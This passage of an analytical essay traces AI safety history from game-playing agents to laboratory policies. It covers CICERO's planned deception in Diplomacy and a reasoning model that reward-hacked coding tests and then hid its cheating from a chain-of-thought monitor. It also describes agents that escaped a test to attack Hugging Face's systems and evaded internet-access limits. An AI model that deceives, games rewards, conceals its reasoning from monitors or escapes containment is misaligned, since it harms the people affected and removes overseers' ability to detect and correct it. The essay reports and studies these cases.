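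Ecoffet and colleagues question whether an agent should stick to its reward at all, whereas other safety researchers usually treat any departure from it as a fault. They note that almost everything people value in human life, including art, justice and love for its own sake, exists because humans stopped putting all their effort into reproducing. An agent that moved beyond its original reward might likewise be better than one that didn't. They don't claim that it would be, and they offer "few confident recommendations" of any kind.

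They suggest running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers to see how far they drift apart. If the copies end up similar, designers have some hope of predicting the outcome. In another experiment they suggest, a system must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a forbidden one, such as crashing into a wall.

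The problem was still open five years later. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) builds on their paper and adds that guidance can stop working as the system changes, so someone has to keep updating it. This is more demanding than getting a reward function right once.

#### Hiding and self-preservation

Bengio and colleagues argue that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent may try to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. While it is weaker than the people in charge of it, it would do best to hide its goals. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, but argue for caution because the harm could be so great. They think such goals could come from reinforcement learning or from imitating people, so this last step of the argument applies to a lone agent as much as to a competing one. Competition strengthens the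 argument because it gives agents practice at dealing with opponents.

### Altman's remark

Altman made his comment in a January 2023 interview, in which he also called capability and alignment research almost the same thing. The source is *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a lightly edited automatic transcript posted by a forum user. Asked how AI systems could come to have different viewpoints, Altman said that society would have to set limits on what the systems may do, and that language models made this easier. He contrasted them with DeepMind's games, in which agents would "try to deceive each other and kill each other", an approach he thought "could have gone in a bad direction". He said that people can tell a language model what they want and which values to follow, and that this worked a little, though not yet perfectly, and would improve.

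Altman named only DeepMind in the interview, but OpenAI had also trained competing agents before it found a faster route to AGI. It had spent three years on bots that killed each other's heroes in Dota 2, and one version had learned to look weak to lure opponents into attacking. Hide-and-seek came out six months after Altman became chief executive. A listener who knew only the interview would think that OpenAI had avoided this kind of work.

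He also did not explain what the bad direction was. Later in the interview he said he worried more about accidental misuse, and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". The remark about games is best read as a passing comparison that favoured his own product. Still, it contains a real argument, that people can tell an agent with no language what they want only through its reward.

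### Would it have worked?

One reply is that the agents' skills were too narrow to pose this danger. A hider that can't apply its shelter-building to other tasks has no general desire for resources either, or at least none it could act on outside the game. Locking away the ramps is a winning move it has learned. Ngo conceded in a footnote that the agents that had mastered Go and StarCraft did not seem to have very general cognitive skills. Bengio and colleagues write that systems confined to one domain, such as chess programs, are unlikely to have the knowledge needed to escape human control.

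Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, went further in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the field's years of work on reinforcement learning in games a misstep, including OpenAI's own. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI, and had worked instead on an agent for web pages as part of the Universe project. He thought such agents came too early because they needed the knowledge that a language model now provides.

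Karpathy was talking about what works, not what is safe, but his point matters for safety because, if games were a dead end, the danger was never close. However, he also explained what the agents lacked, which was an existing understanding of the world. Developers can now supply that by putting a language model inside a game agent, as Google DeepMind did with SIMA 2, and this gives the agent a better chance of carrying what it learns from one setting to another. Poor transfer in 2019 is good evidence about that year's agents but weak evidence about the future systems the critics were describing.

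The evolutionary analogy also gives some reason for optimism. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, and the hiders learned to share the work of closing off a room. Humans came out of a long and brutal contest with some capacity for kindness. With only one example, nobody knows how likely that outcome was. Ecoffet and colleagues think the question is worth studying, since if evolution tends to produce moral creatures, agents developed in the same way might turn out decent too.

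### CICERO, an agent that could talk

Altman's contrast implies that an agent with language is easier to keep honest. Meta had presented a good test of this in November 2022, two months before he spoke. Its agent CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players try to conquer Europe and spend most of their time negotiating in private. Nothing forces players to keep the promises they make.

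CICERO combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted what the other players would do, partly from what they had said, and chose CICERO's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than once.

Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception*, using Meta's own game records. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues count this as planned deception rather than a change of mind.

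Meta's researchers had said that CICERO never intentionally stabbed an ally in the back, because each message matched the moves it was planning at the time. If its plan later changed, it could break a promise that had been sincere. That may explain many of the broken promises, but it doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because the plan against England came before the promise. In 2024 Meta told reporters that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products.

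CICERO is relevant because Meta tried to make it honest and believed that it had succeeded. Deception alone would not be a scandal, since Diplomacy players all know that lying is part of the game, as bluffing is in poker. The agent understood English, but it chose moves that would help it win and then wrote messages to suit them, so language alone did not provide the control that Altman hoped for.

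CICERO is evidence about what happens when someone adds language to a system that plays to win. Its language model only wrote messages for a planner that had learned partly through self-play, so the case doesn't show that language models are as risky as game agents.

### Language models that learn by trial and error

Since 2024, companies have increasingly trained language models with reinforcement learning on hard problems. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written three months after OpenAI described its reasoning model o1, argues that this removes most of what made language models safe. A model trained only to predict text imitates people, so it is under little pressure to become much more capable than they are. It has no training in long-term planning, and it reasons in words that people can read. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards planning and does not limit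 the model to human-level ability. It also rewards the right answer regardless of the written reasoning, so a model could learn to write steps that seem logical but carry hidden information.

The post makes an exception for RLHF, on the grounds that it makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable. One reader doubted this distinction and asked why training on human approval would not also teach a model to plan ahead and deceive. The reader also preferred a weak model that reasons out loud to a strong one that reasons internally, because people can at least read the weak model's reasoning. The reply was that the first priority should be staying below a dangerous level of capability, and the second should be finding the design that reaches a given level most safely.

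Bengio and colleagues give less credit to imitation. People deceive each other and want to stay alive, and a model that learned from their writing could pick up both traits. Even without reinforcement learning, it could outperform the people it learned from by running as thousands of copies that share information quickly. The researchers would prefer an AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own.

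*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, tests the worry about hidden reasoning. Its first author, Bowen Baker, had led the hide-and-seek work. He and his colleagues trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with a reward for code that passed a set of tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program quit early in a way that the grader counted as success. This is the same sort of discovery as box surfing, except that here the score itself was wrong.

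The model often wrote down what it was about to do, so a second language model monitoring its reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. This supports the reader who preferred models that reason out loud. The team then tried to stop the cheating by penalising the model when the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. Baker and his colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even though this leaves some bad behaviour uncorrected, because otherwise they lose their best way of detecting it.

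The penalty was enough to make the model conceal its plans, without any opponent. This suggests that the critics of competing agents put too much weight on competition and too little on the reward. Altman was right that people can tell a language model what they want, which they could not do with the hiders. But in these tasks the model was told to write working code and rewarded for passing the tests, and where the two differed, it learned to follow the reward.

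## From capability results to written rules of caution (2018–2026)

Several people who built these agents later helped decide what their laboratories would publish, release or stop. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had written about the boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, signed the post announcing that OpenAI was withholding a language model. Jakub Pachocki, who trained OpenAI's first learning Dota bot, became the company's chief scientist and in September 2026 called for slowdowns across the industry.

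The evidence that developers learned caution from games and robots is uneven. A causal link counts as documented when a text cites the earlier work or a participant describes the connection. It is plausible when the people, dates and ideas fit but nobody has put the connection in writing. It is unsupported when the only evidence is that one event came after another.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, eight months after its bot beat Dendi and two months before it presented OpenAI Five. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No game bot was close to meeting that definition, and the Charter doesn't name any game or robot project.

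OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Few companies have promised anything like this, but the promise is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. A project with a 45% chance of success would fall short of the Charter's example, though OpenAI might already be racing it. Laboratories also hide their progress from each other, so OpenAI might not find out about a qualifying project in time.

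OpenAI repeated the promise in 2019 when it announced its for-profit arm, saying it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. It cited the clause again in a 2023 statement about planning for AGI. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. That could mean a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the new principles as partly a rationale for OpenAI's more unconventional business moves.

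OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, had for years included a related safeguard, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording over the years and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman's post. Like DeepMind's agreement with Google, the clause was meant to keep AGI out of a large company's hands, and it too depended on what counted as AGI.

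Two other clauses of the Charter are relevant to the game programmes. OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough to influence AGI's effects on society.

This belief about the cutting edge predates OpenAI's work on games, so the idea that games led to it is unsupported. Altman described it to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

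The Dota work more likely affected the Charter's treatment of money. OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. Its founders had spent the previous summer and autumn arguing over who would control a company that could pay for the computers they wanted. A link to Dota is therefore plausible, but no document connects that sentence to the bots.

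Before the Charter gave a safety reason for publishing less, OpenAI had already kept the code of its 2017 bot private, partly to protect its lead over DeepMind. It is hard to tell from outside whether safety or competition explains a given decision not to publish.

### Holding back GPT-2

Nine days after the Charter came out, Clark appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) listed the Dota project among OpenAI's contributions as one of its "demonstrations of the capability of powerful AI systems". He listed AI safety separately and didn't say that one had informed the other.

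He urged caution because AI could be misused. AI software spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world, so he thought traditional controls would not work well. He wanted researchers to develop shared norms instead, so that they would "think twice" before releasing something that others could easily use for harm. He cited a recent report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had written with other groups, and deepfakes, which put a real person's face on someone else's body in a video.

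Ten months later OpenAI could apply this to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation and spam among the possible abuses. Because of these risks, OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

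The post quotes the Charter's sentence about publishing less and describes the decision as possibly an early case of it, so the link from the Charter to GPT-2 is documented. A link from Clark's testimony is plausible, since he was one of the seven people who signed the post and the reasoning is much the same. But nothing connects the decision with faulty rewards or with agents that exploit their environments. The post is about people misusing a model that works as intended, whereas the boat in CoastRunners went wrong without anyone misusing it.

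In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of the model. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of its stance. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it referred to its "original staged release plan", which makes the process sound more settled than it had been.

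| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | How credible people found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers. The last step added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives as a reason for going ahead. Before each step, OpenAI also considered how soon others could build a similar model and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public.

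Outside partners studied the larger models before their release. A centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others after further training on extremist writing. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text. That rate is too low when most text is genuine. Suppose a website checks a million articles, of which 10,000 are synthetic, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The detector catches 9,500 of the synthetic articles but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of its warnings are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one warning in eleven would be wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*,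 a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

### Did staged release work?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI's approach sparked debate but that some researchers still recommend it. One objection is that holding back a model achieves little if others can build it. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that some researchers could already reproduce its results. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

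OpenAI replied that the purpose was delay, so that fewer organisations could release such a model at first and everyone else would have time to prepare. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Some groups that could have undermined the delay also held models back. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of their own system, GROVER. The influence of staged release on these other laboratories is the best evidence that it had any effect.

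Another criticism of staged release is that the developer can choose who examines the model during the delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may soften their findings if they fear losing early access. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access, so that the developer can't punish auditors for unwelcome findings. A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI, which makes image generators, at first let people use its Stable Diffusion model only on hosted computers, but the model's weights leaked twelve days later.

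In 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but wrote that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its practice of releasing each system and learning from how people use it. The only record of that link is his own recollection, and he has the most reason to present the practice as a success. Iterative deployment also differs from the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI used those stages to delay its best model until it had studied the risks, whereas under iterative deployment releasing a system is a way to study its risks, which can justify shipping a product sooner.

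### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

Worry about AI could lead to secrecy even where no games or products were involved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), written mainly in the voice of MIRI researcher Nate Soares, explains why.

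MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance whether a new idea of this kind would also make AI more capable, and he gave two analogies. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries an upper and a lower limit through each calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes the results more trustworthy without making anything faster, and a similar idea about AI would be safe to share. Probability theory doesn't itself distinguish cats from dogs, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning programs that do. If a theory of safe AI resembled probability theory, publishing it might speed up dangerous work.

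Another reason was psychological. Some of MIRI's researchers found themselves shying away from ideas that might have dangerous uses. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone agreed not to share anything outside the group.

MIRI's policy went much further than OpenAI's. OpenAI withheld one finished model for nine months and kept publishing most of its research. MIRI made nondisclosure the default for all its work, so outsiders could no longer check whether it was making progress. A small group of theorists can accept that more easily than a company that needs users and investors.

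Soares wrote that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". He mentioned AlphaGo only as an example of a system nobody needs to fear, because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. The game results plausibly contributed to MIRI's secrecy as part of the general progress that alarmed its staff, but MIRI justified the policy with other arguments. By 2024 MIRI had changed course again and was turning to policy and outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought technical work was unlikely to succeed quickly enough.

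### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest personal ties to OpenAI's early safety work. Dario Amodei, Clark and others left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Amodei had worked on the boat post, on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and on learning from human preferences. Another founder, Jared Kaplan, had led a 2020 study of how language models improve with greater size, more data and more computing power.

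In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some methods of supervision work only if the model is capable enough to take part. This argument has a limit, since OpenAI discovered specification gaming in a boat-racing agent that could barely play one game. But nobody could have used that agent to study whether a model hides its plans, because it had no way to express any.

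Learning from preferences is a documented link between the founders' earlier research and Anthropic's methods, since Anthropic used the technique to train its assistants. A link between the boat and Anthropic's rules is only plausible. The founders had seen that simple agent pursue the wrong goal before they wrote rules for much stronger systems, but they modeled the rules on something else.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined safety levels for AI, modeled on those biologists use for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As a model became capable of more serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet stricter standards of security and testing. It promised to pause if it could not meet them in time. These commitments were more specific than a general intention to be careful, so outsiders could check them.

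Anthropic loosened that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because if a careful laboratory stops while others continue, the others will build the most capable systems. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. The new version requires more public reporting through roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about the dangers, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop.

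### DeepMind and Hassabis's call for caution

In January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared other developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the visit to DeepMind in 2013, recalled that Hassabis had already raised the long-term dangers of AI in their first conversation. On the same visit, Hassabis won over the Google team with an agent that played Breakout. Neither the warning nor the demonstration caused the other, and there is no support for the idea that success in games later made Hassabis cautious.

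The interview does show how DeepMind weighed caution against publishing. In early 2022 it had published its Chinchilla study, which showed other companies how to get more capable language models from the same amount of computing. Hassabis said an internal ethics board had discussed whether it would be wrong to release the study, since less scrupulous firms could use it. DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know". OpenAI had likewise cited the likelihood that others would replicate its work when it released larger versions of GPT-2. The argument is reasonable in a single case, but if every laboratory follows it, each can justify publishing by pointing to what the others are about to publish.

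DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired the board, which was called the Institutional Review Committee. If its members disagreed, DeepMind's executives decided. Asked what would happen if those executives disagreed with Google's parent company, Ibrahim said, "we haven't had that issue yet". Hassabis would not confirm that the older board from the sale to Google existed.

DeepMind's rules became more concrete in May 2024, when it published its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework describes levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels and plans stronger security or limits on release if they are. None of the levels concerns skill in games. The framework resembles Anthropic's policy of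 eight months earlier much more than anything DeepMind wrote about AlphaGo or AlphaStar, so a link to that policy is plausible, but a direct link to the game programmes is unsupported.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

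OpenAI had described the same general danger almost ten years earlier, after a far smaller case in the game CoastRunners. The boat stayed inside its game, whereas these agents, which could use computers and divide up work, attacked another company's network in pursuit of a score. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's experience with the boat caused the attack or could have prevented it.

OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got round limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Late that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*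 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### "An Alien Mind"

Between those two pauses, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after several projects had kept improving as they grew. In a footnote he named self-play, robotics and a language model that was a forerunner of GPT. As a result, OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few lines of research that could grow with it.

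This documents how the work on games and robots contributed to OpenAI's desire for more computing power. Sutskever's emails from 2017 support Pachocki's account, but it is still a recollection, and Pachocki singles out the language model as the most notable of the three "in retrospect". His account doesn't show how far OpenAI would have gone based on the language results alone.

Pachocki dates his caution to the middle of 2023 rather than to Dota. That was when an experiment convinced him that OpenAI could train models to reason at length. He and a colleague called Szymon, presumably Szymon Sidor from the Dota team, spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Games contributed to his caution only indirectly, by helping to persuade OpenAI to build the bigger systems that alarmed him.

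Much of Pachocki's essay is about how hard it is to know what a model will do in a new situation. He wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to one rule, against manipulating people, but broke the spirit of others. OpenAI had relied mainly on the method that Baker and his colleagues recommended, which was to read a model's written reasoning without training that reasoning directly. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a post on LessWrong, called the situation alarming.

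Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or international bodies set shared safety standards, which outside auditors could help to enforce. He wanted those standards to build on existing company policies, including Anthropic's.

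His strongest reason for continuing to build much smarter models quickly was that people will need capable AI to protect computer systems from other AI, but he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The company was warning about AI that speeds up its own development, and it was also measuring how much of the work its agents already did. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the same day the essay appeared.

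### Leading in order to be safe

Altman's 2015 email, the Charter, Anthropic's *Core Views* and Pachocki's essay all express the belief that a laboratory must be among the leaders to make AI safe.

Read generously, this is a strategy for gaining influence. People listen to Pachocki because he runs research at a leading laboratory, and Hugging Face might not have copied the staged release if nobody had wanted the model. Access to capable models also matters for safety research. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Pachocki cites learning from human preferences and monitoring written reasoning as safety methods that were closely tied to general progress in AI. The first example is doubtful, because the 2017 experiments did not require a leading model. The second fits better, because it requires a model that reasons in writing.

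Read less generously, the belief lets every competitor justify racing. Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with AGI, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful laboratory joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15%. But competition makes both of them hurry. If haste adds h percentage points to each one's risk, the total is

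½ × (10 + h) + ½ × (20 + h) = 15 + h

Joining makes the world safer only if h is less than 5. In general, the risk added by haste must be less than p × (r − c), where p is the careful laboratory's chance of finishing first, r is the risk from the careless laboratory, and c is the risk from the careful one. Nobody knows any of these quantities. Each laboratory tends to see itself as the careful one, so both can conclude from this calculation that they should join, and leave everyone worse off.

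Pachocki comes close to admitting this. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards self-improving AI because doing so is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but also that greatly speeding up AI research is not necessarily the right choice for researchers as a whole. He asks for outside rules instead of relying on OpenAI's restraint because both statements can be true.

If the generous reading is right, a leading laboratory should give something up when safety requires it. In 2026 OpenAI halted valuable training and shelved a model, which supports this reading. But its agents had already broken into another company by then, and the first pause lasted only two weeks. Anthropic's change of policy supports the other reading, because the new policy made stopping depend on how far behind Anthropic's competitors were.
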